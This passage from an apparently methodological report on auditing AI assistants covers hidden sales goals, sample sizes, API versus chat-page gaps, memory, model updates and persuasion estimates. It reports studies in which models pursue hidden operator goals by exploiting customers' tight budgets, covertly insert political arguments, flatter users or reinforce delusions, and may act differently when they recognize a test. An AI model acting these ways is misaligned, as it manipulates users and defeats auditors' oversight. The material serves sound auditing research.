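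Results on the other topics were mixed. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. The version instructed to manipulate strengthened more people's existing preferences than the version with only a hidden goal, but it did not reverse significantly more of them, although it had in the health studies. However, the researchers graded tactics only in the policy conversations, the one topic for which they had checked their model grader, using 499 replies and 5,401 human annotations. It is therefore unknown whether the health and finance results varied with how often the AI actually used the tactics.

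Akbulut and colleagues also looked at which tactics appeared in individual policy conversations. People were less likely to move toward the model's side if it had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had maligned others or made them doubt their surroundings. These correlations are exploratory and not corrected for the number tested, and the model did not use the tactics at random. It may have used fear when someone was already resisting, which would make fear look less effective than it is. Still, if some tactics repel people and others work, the total number of tactics used is unlikely to predict influence.

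*CogManip* reports conflicting evidence. Yue and colleagues ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios each and found a correlation of −0.89 between the total tactic score and the user's resistance. But GPT-4o played the user in every dialogue, and a version of the same model did the scoring. Each of the 65 data points was also an average over many dialogues, which removes most of the noise and makes the correlation much stronger than it would be for individual conversations. DeepMind's evidence deserves more weight because it comes from people. A tactic count is still useful as a record of how the assistant behaves.

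### Detecting a hidden sales goal

An outside auditor may see only the conversation. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how much a conversation reveals. They wrote 540 scenarios, each an everyday decision between two options, and had 15 models play a company's customer assistant. They first asked each model for its recommendation 20 times with no sales goal. If the model clearly preferred one option, they told it to sell the other. In one scenario, an airline customer with very little money can take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. With no sales goal, one model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's tight budget as a reason to take the voucher.

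Fourteen of the 15 models followed the hidden goal. Among the nine open-source models, the share of replies pushing the chosen option rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. To test whether the models exploited customers' circumstances, the researchers wrote matching messages in which the customer said either that money was extremely tight or that it was not an issue. The sales goal raised the rate of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it was not an issue (95% interval: 8.3 to 12.4).

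Small models trained on labeled examples could tell a push that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary sales talk with 79% accuracy from the reply alone, and with 83% accuracy when they were also given the customer's message. Guessing would have scored 50%. General-purpose models given only a description of what to look for averaged at most 62%, so auditors should not assume that a standard chatbot is a good grader.

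Detecting whether an operator was behind a push was much harder, because models sometimes push an option without any instruction. Jiang and colleagues scored detectors on this by how often they ranked a push that came from a sales goal above one that did not. Guessing would again score 50%.

| How the model had to pursue the goal | Open-source models | Closed-source models |
|---|---|---|
| Openly | 94.9% | 93.7% |
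| Secretly, writing like a balanced adviser | 61.2% | 53.3% |
| Secretly, giving only plain facts | 48.0% | not reported |

People did little better with the secret goals. Two annotators correctly judged 56% and 66% of a sample of 50. Training the detectors on several styles of instruction, including secret ones, raised their score from 53.3% to 84.3%, but an auditor may not have examples of the style that a particular operator uses.

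These figures probably overstate the detectors' performance somewhat. The researchers tested the detectors only on replies that two model judges had labeled the same way, which leaves out the most ambiguous ones, and the judges' agreement on exploitation was only 0.60 (alpha). The test set was also half positive cases. In a more realistic mix, where 9.1% of replies were exploitative pushes, about a third of the detectors' flags were wrong, averaged across stricter and looser thresholds.

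The "plain facts" row is the closest to the rent-control line. A single answer that selects true facts may not show why the assistant selected them. Jiang and colleagues knew which pushes came from the goal because they had asked the same questions without it. An auditor who compares many answers from two versions has the same advantage.

### How many conversations to run

The covert assistant in the eight-week field test brought up a universal basic income (UBI) in 3.4% of conversations. If each conversation has a probability $p$ of containing such an insertion, and the conversations are independent, the chance of missing it in all $n$ of them is $(1-p)^n$. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, auditors need

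$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

For $p = 0.034$ this gives 87 conversations. By the same formula, 87 conversations without an insertion are good evidence that the rate is below 3.4%, but not that it is zero. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 conversations.

Better opening messages reduce the number of conversations needed. When Velez and colleagues replayed 100 opening messages from the practice weeks, the assistant with the anti-UBI prompt brought up UBI in 23% of the conversations. At that rate, 12 conversations are enough. The researchers had not written those messages to provoke the assistant, so an auditor who asks about layoffs or taxes might need even fewer. But an opening that mentions UBI would be useless, because any assistant would then discuss it.

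A single sighting is incriminating only if an innocent assistant almost never does the same thing. That was true of UBI in the field test, but other subjects come up more often. Suppose, hypothetically, that an unaltered assistant would mention the policy in 1% of conversations. Auditors would then have to compare the rates of two versions, $p_1$ and $p_2$. With the usual 5% threshold and 80% power, the number of conversations needed per version is approximately

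$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

If the altered assistant makes insertions in 3.4% of conversations and the unaltered one in 1%, auditors need about 580 conversations per version. They should expect around 20 insertions from the altered assistant and 6 from the unaltered one.

| Aim | Insertion rate of 3.4% | Insertion rate of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| See at least one insertion (95% chance) | 87 | 12 |
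| Distinguish it from an innocent rate of 1% (80% power) | 580 per version | about 40 per version |

(The formula gives 30 for the last cell, but it is unreliable for such small counts, and an exact test needs nearer 40.)

Grading errors increase the number of conversations needed. A grader that catches 90% of insertions but also flags 4% of conversations without one would flag 6.9% of the altered assistant's conversations and 4.9% of the unaltered one's. Because the difference is smaller and the background rate higher than with perfect grading, the auditors would need about 2,000 conversations per version instead of 580. More than half of the flags on the altered assistant would be false. Having a person check every flagged conversation removes most of this problem, and is feasible with a few hundred flags.

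Auditors can't detect the rent-control line by checking whether an answer mentions rent control, because users have asked about rents and an honest assistant may well mention it. They have to compare average slant scores instead, and can calculate the number of conversations needed per version with the formula for comparing two groups of people, $15.7/d^2$. If scores for the same version vary with a standard deviation of 4 points and the line shifts them by 2 points, then $d = 0.5$ and 63 conversations per version are enough. Researchers would need to survey thousands of people to detect the line's effect on opinion.

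### Why repeating one prompt is not enough

All of these numbers assume independent conversations. Sending one prompt 87 times does not produce 87 independent conversations, because the repetitions share the features of that prompt that make an insertion more or less likely. Answers to a repeated prompt can be very similar. In Jiang and colleagues' first step, the model chose the same option in at least 80% of its clear answers over 20 attempts in about 96% of the combinations of model and scenario.

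In the extreme case, a prompt either always triggers the insertion or never does, and 3.4% of prompts trigger it. The chance of finding it with 87 conversations then depends on how many different prompts the auditors use:

| Design | Chance of seeing an insertion |
|---|---|
| 1 prompt, 87 times | 3.4% |
| 29 prompts, 3 times each | 63% |
| 87 prompts, once each | 95% |

Real prompts are less extreme, and the sample-size formula for experiments that randomize whole households or towns applies to them. If auditors run each prompt $m$ times and a share $\rho$ of the variation in scores lies between prompts, they need $1 + (m-1)\rho$ times as many conversations as they would if all the conversations were independent. With 20 runs per prompt and $\rho = 0.5$, the factor is 10.5, so an audit of 580 conversations built from 29 prompts would give only as much information as about 55 independent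 ones.

Asking both versions the same questions removes differences that would come from using different prompts. But the new line can still affect answers to some prompts more than others, so a result from 29 prompts may not apply to other prompts. Repeating a question helps show how an assistant handles that question, but an auditor who wants to know how it handles a subject should use most of the conversations to test new wordings and situations.

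The analysis also has to reflect the design. Jiang and colleagues calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling whole scenarios, each with all its replies. Resampling single replies would have made the intervals too narrow. Conversations can also become linked by accident. Atkinson and Saproza sent their German voters to Gemini in files of 20, so its recommendation for one voter could have influenced the next. Auditors should start a new conversation each time and, unless they are testing memory, make sure the assistant carries nothing over.

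### The price of searching many topics

An auditor who doesn't know which topic an operator might have slanted has to test many. With 200 topics and a 5% threshold, about 10 will look suspicious even if nothing has changed. In *DeliberationBench*, for example, the six models' effects differed on one of 12 topics, emissions targets, with a p-value of 0.01. If the models had identical effects on every topic, there would still be an 11% chance of at least one result that extreme, and the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

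One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by 200. In the example with rates of 3.4% and 1%, each topic then needs about 1,500 conversations per version instead of 580, for a total of 600,000. Testing in two rounds takes fewer conversations. The first round uses 580 conversations per version on every topic, or 232,000 in all, and flags each topic with a p-value below 5%. The second retests the flagged topics with new prompts. If nothing has changed, the first round flags about 10 topics by chance. Retesting them adds about 11,600 conversations and leaves 0.5 false alarms on average.

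However, both rounds must now detect a real slant, and with 80% power in each, the chance of that is only 64%. Doubling the number of conversations in the second round raises the chance to 78% but requires about 11,600 more conversations.

The number of tests can also grow unnoticed. An audit that scores stance, omissions, confidence, sources and tactics runs five tests on each topic, or 60 a year if it repeats them monthly. Auditors who publish only the topic that looked worst should say how many others they examined, because a p-value of 0.01 is strong evidence from a single planned test but almost none if it is the lowest of 200.

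## Whether synthetic users see what real users see

Auditors can measure precisely how an assistant treats synthetic users and still be wrong about how it treats real users. Synthetic users may reach a different version of the assistant, and they lack the history a regular user has with it. The operator may also change the assistant during the audit or treat suspected test traffic differently. Running more conversations will not correct these errors, so auditors have to check for each one separately.

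### Chat pages and programming interfaces

Auditors often use an API because it is faster and cheaper than a chat page. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* tests how much this choice matters. Between March and May 2026, the researchers sent the same prompts to seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems through both the API and the chat page. The prompts came from nine benchmarks (standard question sets for scoring models) on subjects such as science, mathematics, social bias and flattery.

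The researchers tried to make the route, browser or API, the only difference. They turned off memory and, where they could, web search, and they gave all of a provider's accounts the same subscription. Each of the five runs started in a new browser profile, and each question in a new chat. Their software prepared a question in every browser window and API connection and, once all were ready, submitted it everywhere within seconds, so an update between the two measurements could not explain a difference.

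On average, the systems were 3.4 percentage points more accurate through the API than on the chat page, with gaps for individual systems ranging from 1.9 to 4.6 points. They were also more consistent through the API, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% on the chat page. GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark when both were tested through the API. Auditors who saved old answers from the API and collected new ones from the chat page could therefore easily mistake the effect of that switch for a change of model.

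The largest average gap was on the benchmark most relevant to pandering, which contains 100 pairs of stories about personal conflicts. The narrator is in the right in one story of each pair and in the wrong in the other, so a model that finds neither narrator at fault is siding with whoever is asking. The table shows how often each system did this.

| System | API | API with a copied system prompt | Chat page |
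|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 Instant | 32% | 44% | 29% |
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 15% | 27% | 24% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27% | not tested | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23% | 24% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 12% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 14% | 44% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 13% | not tested | 21% |

Six of the seven systems sided with both narrators more often on the chat page than through the API, and Claude Haiku did so twice as often. An API audit would have given too low an estimate of how much most of these assistants flatter their users.

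The middle column shows API results after the researchers added publicly circulated system prompts to imitate the chat page. The prompts brought GPT 5.4 close to its chat-page result, overshot for Gemini, and moved Claude Opus in the wrong direction. Across all the benchmarks, they made the API about as inconsistent as the chat page but did not reduce the typical accuracy gap. The cause of the gap is unknown, because the copied prompts may have been incomplete or out of date, and the companies do not disclose whether the chat page and the API use the same model version.

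The direction of the gap between API and web results can vary by model. In one round of tests in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Grok 4.1 Fast consistently scored 75 for endorsing a pseudoscientific claim through the API but averaged 5.5 on the web, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) compares seven models' answers to psychological questionnaires and finds less hostility through the API than in the consumer products, which might be expected to have stricter safeguards.

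Those tests used set questions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compares the two routes over whole conversations. The researchers took 14 opening messages about conspiracies, delusions and homemade scientific theories, and tried each one on ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 by both routes, making 56 conversations of 20 turns. The model Kimi K2 simulated the user, and for the chat page, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand. Two of them graded each reply for harmful behavior, such as flattering the user or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

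ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the API as on the chat page, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 differed less and behaved somewhat worse on the chat page. An auditor comparing the two versions through the API would therefore overestimate how much ChatGPT-5 had improved. An equal error in both versions would cancel out, but the API made ChatGPT-4o look worse and ChatGPT-5 look better than they were on the chat page. ChatGPT-5 still showed only about a third as much harmful behavior as ChatGPT-4o on the chat page.

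These figures are rough because there were only 14 conversations per combination of model and route, and a ratio of 40 usually means the smaller number was close to zero. The two human graders also agreed only moderately, with correlations of 0.41 for individual behaviors and 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals. The main results were the same with either grader's scores, so their disagreement probably does not explain the largest gaps.

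Auditors who want to use an API can check it against the chat page by running part of the audit on both. As in a comparison of two versions, 63 conversations on each should be enough to detect a 2-point gap in slant. With ten messages per conversation, the chat-page conversations take about 13 hours at the benchmark researchers' limit of 150 messages every three hours. An audit of an update should run this check on both versions if they are still available, since the gap between API and chat page may differ from one version to the other. Where the results disagree, the chat page better reflects what users see.

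### Accounts without a past

A synthetic user's new account on the chat page still differs from a regular user's account because the system has not yet stored any notes about the user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data that 80 regular ChatGPT users had obtained under European data-protection law and donated. ChatGPT had recorded 2,050 memory entries for 65 of these people, or about 32 each. The users had explicitly asked for only 4% of the entries. Just over half contained psychological information, such as a note that a user fears failure, especially in major career decisions.

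Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, tested whether real accounts get different answers than the API gives. They had 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users paste 13 set prompts into their own accounts and copy back the replies. When the prompt asked for five companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of API answers but only 35% of those from real accounts. Real accounts also got more varied answers to all nine prompts that asked for recommendations.

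Personalization may not explain all of this difference, because the real accounts also accessed the system through a different interface. The later benchmark study found that chat pages were less consistent than APIs even with personalization turned off.

Wang and colleagues also tried three kinds of sock puppet. They gave the model a random past conversation from WildChat, a past conversation relevant to the question, or a short profile of the user. The profiles tended to produce the most varied answers, more varied even than those real users got. But puppets can get answers as varied as real users' without getting the same ones. For example, an assistant might recommend ten news sites to the puppets and ten completely different sites to real users. Auditors therefore have to compare the content of the answers as well as how much they vary.

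How much a user's history increases an assistant's agreeableness depends on the model. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used conversations from 38 students, who averaged 90 messages each. A memory profile based on these conversations made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more likely to give overly agreeable personal advice, Claude Sonnet 4 33% more likely and GPT-4.1 Mini 16% more likely. It made no significant difference to Llama 4 Scout or GPT 5.1. An audit that uses empty accounts could therefore underestimate overly agreeable advice much more in some assistants than in others.

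Auditors can give a synthetic user an invented history, but the history itself can make a model agree more. Jain and colleagues found that even synthetic conversations unrelated to the user increased agreement, by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro. If only some personas have a history, auditors may mistake this general effect for a response to the personas' views. They can reduce this risk by giving every persona a history of the same length and varying only the part that reveals those views.

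Clearing an account's memory may not remove everything the assistant has stored. *FORGETMENOT* describes about 3,800 sessions with five commercial assistants, in which the researchers supplied invented personal details and later tried to retrieve them. The memory lists visible to users contained about 20% fewer details than the assistants had kept. After the researchers deleted everything, all five assistants still revealed some of the details. Auditors who need a blank account should therefore open a new one.

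To measure how much an account's history matters, auditors can recruit consenting users who are about to ask about rents. Each user writes an opening message, which the auditors send at the same time from the user's own account and a new one. They then do the same with an opening message written by a synthetic user. The slant scores below are invented, and negative scores indicate a slant against rent control.

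| Author of the opening | User's own account | New account |
|---|---|---|
| Real user | −4 | −2 |
| Synthetic user | −3 | −1 |

The user's history moves the answer 2 points against rent control (the difference across either row), and their own wording moves it 1 point (the difference down either column). An ordinary audit would measure only the bottom right cell and report −1, but the real user gets −4. The check needs dozens of users because their histories differ. Each should send only a few test messages because the assistant may remember them.

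The check covers only the first reply. For the rest of the conversation, auditors can compare their transcripts with ones donated by real users to see whether synthetic users write messages of similar length, give up as early and change the subject as often. In one conversation in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the synthetic user reported riding in an ambulance and arriving at a hospital while still chatting with ChatGPT. The researchers acknowledge that they had not calibrated their synthetic user against real conversations.

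Donated data can be unrepresentative too. The participants in Dash and colleagues' study had each used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations, and nearly three quarters were men. Synthetic users modeled on them would be a poor guide to how the assistant responds to someone in their first week of using it.

### Updates and experiments during an audit

An audit that takes several weeks may start on one version of an assistant and finish on another. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compares replies from the ChatGPT-5 chat model in August and October 2025, when its name in OpenAI's API was the same. In August, harmful behavior was about ten times as common as helpful behavior. In October, helpful behavior was more common by a similar ratio. The August results came from another project, Spiral-Bench, so differences in procedure might have contributed. But ChatGPT-4o got roughly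 the same results in both months, so a change to ChatGPT-5 is the likelier explanation.

Auditors can detect such changes by repeating a fixed set of questions, as in Kröger and Barkett's simulation. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues did this almost daily from July to November 2024 for *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models* (2025). They wrote 573 questions about the US presidential election and put each to 12 models in 22 ways, for example with "I am a Democrat" in front. Three of the models were versions of other models with web search added. The study collected 16 million answers, according to Kulp (2025) in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*.

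Some of the questions, such as how the election process works, had answers that should not depend on the news. Others, such as which candidate voters trusted on an issue, were about current events. If answers to both kinds change on the same day, the model has probably changed, whereas a change only in answers about current events may reflect the news. An audit of AI answers about rent control could ask both how the policy works and what legislators are doing about it.

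To compare millions of answers, the researchers converted each one into a list of 384 numbers, called an *embedding*, that represents its meaning. They then measured how far each day's embedding $u$ was from the average $\bar{u}$ for the same question and model:

$$\text{distance} = 1 - \frac{u \cdot \bar{u}}{\|u\|\,\|\bar{u}\|}$$

The distance is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. A lasting jump in the average distance means the answers have changed, but their political content may not have. For example, after one jump, a typical refusal by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to predict the vote began with an apology, while the typical refusal before it had not.

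On October 2, GPT-4o's answers shifted because OpenAI had pointed the model's name to a newer version. The shift on September 3 is harder to explain because it affected several Claude and GPT models at once. Cen and colleagues interpret it as a change in the models, with an unclear cause. But rival companies are unlikely to have changed their models on the same day, and the researchers had requested a fixed, dated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also switched to a different Perplexity model on September 3, so they may have changed something else in their software that day. To check for this, auditors can send the same questions to a model that they run on their own computer and never update. If its answers also shift, the change came from the auditors' side.

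The study cost about $33,000, plus $11,300 in credits from OpenAI and Google. It used only APIs because the chat products of the time had strict usage limits, and the researchers would have needed new accounts every day to keep past chats from influencing the answers.

In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, an August article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that this kind of monitoring should be permanent, because nobody can go back and query an assistant as it was last month. They recommend asking each question 15 to 25 times per round to get a reliable result. Repeats are more useful here than in a one-off audit, because every round uses the same prompts, so the prompts' peculiarities cancel out when rounds are compared.

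*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, an existing monitor that Metaxa helped build. Every two weeks it asked models to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social topics and recorded refusals. GPT-4.1 began to refuse more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began to refuse text about abortion pills in early September. Metaxa and Engler report that the abortion refusals returned to their usual level a week later. They caution that such data cannot prove what caused a change. Chance could also explain a brief rise, since testing AI Watchman's 52 categories at the 5% level would produce two or three false alarms per round on average.

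Monitoring a chat page this thoroughly would be slow. Asking one question on each of 421 topics 20 times requires 8,420 messages, which would take a week of nonstop work at 150 messages every three hours. Auditors could instead monitor a few dozen topics on the chat page and the rest through the API.

The provider's own A/B tests can also mislead auditors, because two accounts may get different variants on the same day. Suppose the synthetic supporter of rent control always uses one account and the opponent always uses another. If the provider is testing a new variant on half of all accounts, the two personas have a 50% chance of getting different variants, and the auditors could mistake the variant's effect for pandering. They can avoid this by rotating personas among accounts or, if memory is on, by giving each persona several accounts.

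*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* tested three accounts on each of four systems with the same 200 questions about social bias and found no significant differences between accounts. Three accounts have a 75% chance of including both variants if a system splits accounts evenly between two, but an 86% chance of missing a variant that only 5% of accounts receive. Auditors would need 59 accounts for a 95% chance of including at least one with that rarer variant.

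### Whether an assistant can recognize a test

A provider might recognize test traffic from patterns of use, and a model might recognize it from the conversation. This can happen without any intent to deceive, since providers already run defenses against automated traffic for other reasons. But an operator that wanted to hide a slant would have a motive to show suspected auditors the unslanted version.

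The evidence that models treat synthetic users differently is better than the evidence that providers do. Developers have reported that models sometimes write in their reasoning that a conversation looks like a test. Törnberg and Schimmel's audit also suggests that wording a question like a survey item can change a model's political answers, even if the provider treats all users alike.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* includes a limited check of whether providers send a single benchmark question in a new chat to a different model than a question in a longer conversation. ChatGPT Instant answered 93.7% of questions correctly in new chats and 93.9% in the main runs, and Claude Haiku answered 83.1% and 84.0% correctly. Neither difference was significant. However, all the questions came from a benchmark, so a provider that recognized them could have treated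 both conditions as tests. The paper also describes the main runs inconsistently. An appendix describes the questions as one continuous series, but the main text describes a new chat for each question. If the main text is correct, the check compared two identical conditions.

If an assistant behaves better when it detects a test, an audit that finds a slant has probably underestimated it, and an audit that finds none is weaker evidence that none exists. An audit can also overestimate the slant, for example if the model detects signs that the user is an academic and tailors its answers to the views it associates with academics.

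Auditors can compare synthetic users directly with real ones by asking consenting users to send some of the audit's questions from their own accounts on the same days. A difference in the answers would not prove that the assistant had detected the test, because the real accounts' histories could also have caused it. Repeating the comparison with memory turned off would remove much of that influence. A cooperative provider could also let an independent reviewer check its logs to see whether the audit's accounts received the same variants as other accounts.

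Donated conversations that predate the audit are harder to fake, since the people in them were not testing anything. Dash and colleagues' analysis covered 1,058 conversations. If an assistant inserted a hidden argument as often as the one in Velez and colleagues' field experiment, a set that size would contain about 36 examples. But if abortion came up as rarely as it did in that experiment, the set would probably contain no conversations about it. To check a subject that rare, auditors would have to ask consenting users to raise it.

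## Estimating a population effect from both kinds of test

Even an audit that sees exactly what real users see measures only the assistant's answers. To estimate how far the rent-control line moves opinion among all users, investigators have to combine the audit with usage logs and an experiment on people. They multiply the share of users who meet the slanted answers by the average effect on those users. Since people differ in both respects, they should do this group by group and add up the results:

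$$\text{average shift} = \sum_g w_g \times p_g \times e_g$$

Here $w_g$ is group $g$'s share of all users, $p_g$ is the share of the group that receives a slanted answer, and $e_g$ is the average effect on those who do. Estimating $p_g$ requires both logs, to count how many users ask about rents, and an audit, to measure how often the assistant gives such users a slanted answer. An experiment with people is needed to estimate $e_g$.

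An invented example shows why the groups matter:

| Group | Share of users | Share exposed | Effect on exposed users | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politically engaged | 10% | 40% | 0.04 SD | 0.0016 SD |
| Everyone else | 90% | 5% | 0.10 SD | 0.0045 SD |
| All users | 100% | 8.5% | | 0.0061 SD |

An experiment that assigned a random sample of these users to a slanted conversation would find an average effect of 0.094 SD. Multiplying that by the overall exposure of 8.5% gives 0.0080 SD, which overestimates the population effect by about 30% because the people who ask most about politics are the hardest to persuade.

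The error could also go the other way. A commenter on Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* suggests that people ask about things they are unsure of, which would make them easier to persuade than average. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives this some support. Users were much more likely to ask Claude for help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, where few voters have firm views, than in better-known contests.

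### From a share of conversations to a share of users

The best public figures on exposure come from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analyzes 250,000 US conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and 5.75% fell into a much broader category of politics, public policy and social issues. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built for their field experiment, about 0.7% of conversations were about the midterms.

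These shares depend heavily on how politics is defined. Free Systems used a different Anthropic dataset, from April and May, and put politics at about 0.5% of US conversations, about the same as home furnishing. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports 3 to 4% in two public collections of chatbot logs, using a classifier meant to catch anything that touches on politics.

The share of conversations about elections also changes quickly. On Election Day, more than 5% of US Claude conversations were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. An operator that slanted its answers only in the last days of a campaign could therefore reach far more people than a September figure implies.

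None of these figures is a share of users. Someone who has many conversations has many chances to raise a subject. The covert group in the eight-week test averaged 65 conversations per user. If each conversation independently had a 0.51% chance of being about elections, about 28% of users would raise the subject at least once in 65 conversations ($1 - 0.9949^{65} \approx 0.28$). But conversations are not independent, because some people return to a subject repeatedly. In the extreme case, half a percent of users would have all the conversations about elections and talk about nothing else.

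In the eight-week test, the assistant brought up a universal basic income in 3.4% of conversations. The same calculation predicts that 89% of the group would have encountered the topic, but only 60% did. An operator can avoid this problem by using its logs to count the users who encountered the topic. Outsiders who know only the share of conversations in which it came up need to allow for a wide range in the share of users who encountered it.

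### Receiving a message and accepting it

In a framework published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026, Chen and colleagues apply the same multiplication to political campaigns. They measured acceptance in two survey experiments with 10,417 people in total. In the first, a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised support for giving undocumented immigrants in-state college tuition by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained five weeks later. A three-minute video of a teacher worked equally well. In the second, which covered three issues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than 30- to 60-second campaign ads.

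To measure reception, the researchers bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot. One ad offered a dollar for doing so. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) wrote at least two messages. If all of them moved by the 5 points that lasted, the average shift among everyone who saw the ad would be

$$0.0088 \times 5 \approx 0.04 \text{ percentage points}$$

Among 130 million American adults, that is about 57,000 votes.

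Chen and colleagues also estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video ads. They had asked 12 experts how much of an ad's effect in a survey experiment would survive in the real world. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for the ads but assumed that the chatbot would keep its full effect. The chatbot's advantage depends on that 1% figure, because with the other figures unchanged, persuading one voter with ads would cost $50 if they kept 2% of their effect and about $7 if they kept 14%.

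Newer models have changed the acceptance half of the calculation. In their later benchmark with 19,145 people, Chen and colleagues found that four models released in 2025 moved opinion on the tuition question by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign ad.

### Why a user count is the wrong multiplier

The overt chat at the end of the eight-week test moved a hypothetical ballot measure by 21 percentage points, while the covert version, which ran in ordinary use, moved it by only about 1 point. The overt result therefore doesn't show that the operator of an assistant with 100 million users could change 21 million votes.

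Correcting for exposure removes only a factor of two from the tenfold gap between the overt and covert effects. Paid chats also stay on the subject for longer, and researchers usually ask for opinions minutes afterward. The participants may also differ from ordinary users. When Chen and colleagues compared transcripts, people from the recruitment service Prolific seemed more willing to engage with the chatbot, or easier to persuade, than people who came through the Meta ads.

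An experiment meant to estimate $e_g$ should therefore resemble the real encounter it represents. For the rent-control line, participants would ask their own questions about rents, get one slanted answer among many ordinary ones, and report their views some weeks later.

### A worked example with ranges

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users, and the investigators have a 95% range for each input. The numbers in this example are invented, but the range for the effect includes 0.068 SD, the effect Velez and colleagues estimated for users who encountered the covert argument.

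| Input | Source | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who ask about rents | Usage logs | 2% | 4% | 8% |
| Share of them who get a slanted answer | Audit | 60% | 73% | 90% |
| Effect on each user who gets one | Experiment with people | 0.04 SD | 0.08 SD | 0.16 SD |

Multiplying the middle values gives 0.0024 SD. On an evenly split yes-no question, that is 0.12 percentage points, or a net change of about 120,000 people.

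Multiplying all the low values and then all the high ones gives a range from 0.0005 to 0.0115 SD. This is too wide, because three independent estimates are unlikely to be at the same extreme together. A better method is to express each range as a factor above and below its middle value, here 2, 1.22 and 2, and combine the factors on a logarithmic scale:

$$\ln F = \sqrt{(\ln 2)^2 + (\ln 1.22)^2 + (\ln 2)^2} \approx 1.0, \qquad F \approx 2.7$$

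Dividing and multiplying the middle estimate by 2.7 gives a range from 0.0009 to 0.0064 SD, or a net change of roughly 43,000 to 320,000 people.

A perfect audit would reduce $F$ only from 2.72 to 2.67, while an exact count of the users who ask about rents would reduce it to 2.1. Outsiders in this position would therefore learn more from usage data than from adding thousands of conversations to the audit.

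This method fails if an input could be zero, because zero has no logarithm. The 95% interval for the effect of the covert argument on exposed users reaches down to zero, so an investigator using that estimate would instead draw thousands of random values for each input and multiply them. The lower end of the resulting interval would be about zero, however precisely the investigator knew the exposure.

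### Replacing people with simulated ones

The evidence so far is against estimating the effect $e_g$ by having language models play the participants and report how their views change. The approach is attractive because the effect is the most expensive input to measure.

*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) shows that simulated participants can give realistic answers even when their estimates of persuasion are wrong. Three small models imitated, one by one, the participants in a randomized experiment with 11 climate messages and 59,508 people in 62 countries. The models predicted people's answers nearly as accurately as simple regressions did. But their estimates of the messages' effects were off by about 9 points on average on a 100-point scale, twice the regressions' error. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that produced the most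 realistic answers, the estimated effects became less accurate in eight of nine cases.

Better models do not remove the difficulty. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, with 391 British participants who read Reddit comments on topics such as a universal basic income. Without the participants' real starting views, all six failed. Given those views, five showed no statistically significant bias, but their average final ratings were still off by 0.01 to 0.07 points on a five-point scale. For comparison, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on such a scale. Comparing two variants would cancel some of the error, but not necessarily all of it.

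Simulated people are also persuaded by different things than real people are. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people say whether an argument changed their mind. One reply in each pair had changed someone's mind and the other had not. When judging each reply separately, the models were wrong 41 to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Replies with new content were more likely to persuade people, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. The models' judgments were much closer to one another than to the humans', so averaging several models would not help much.

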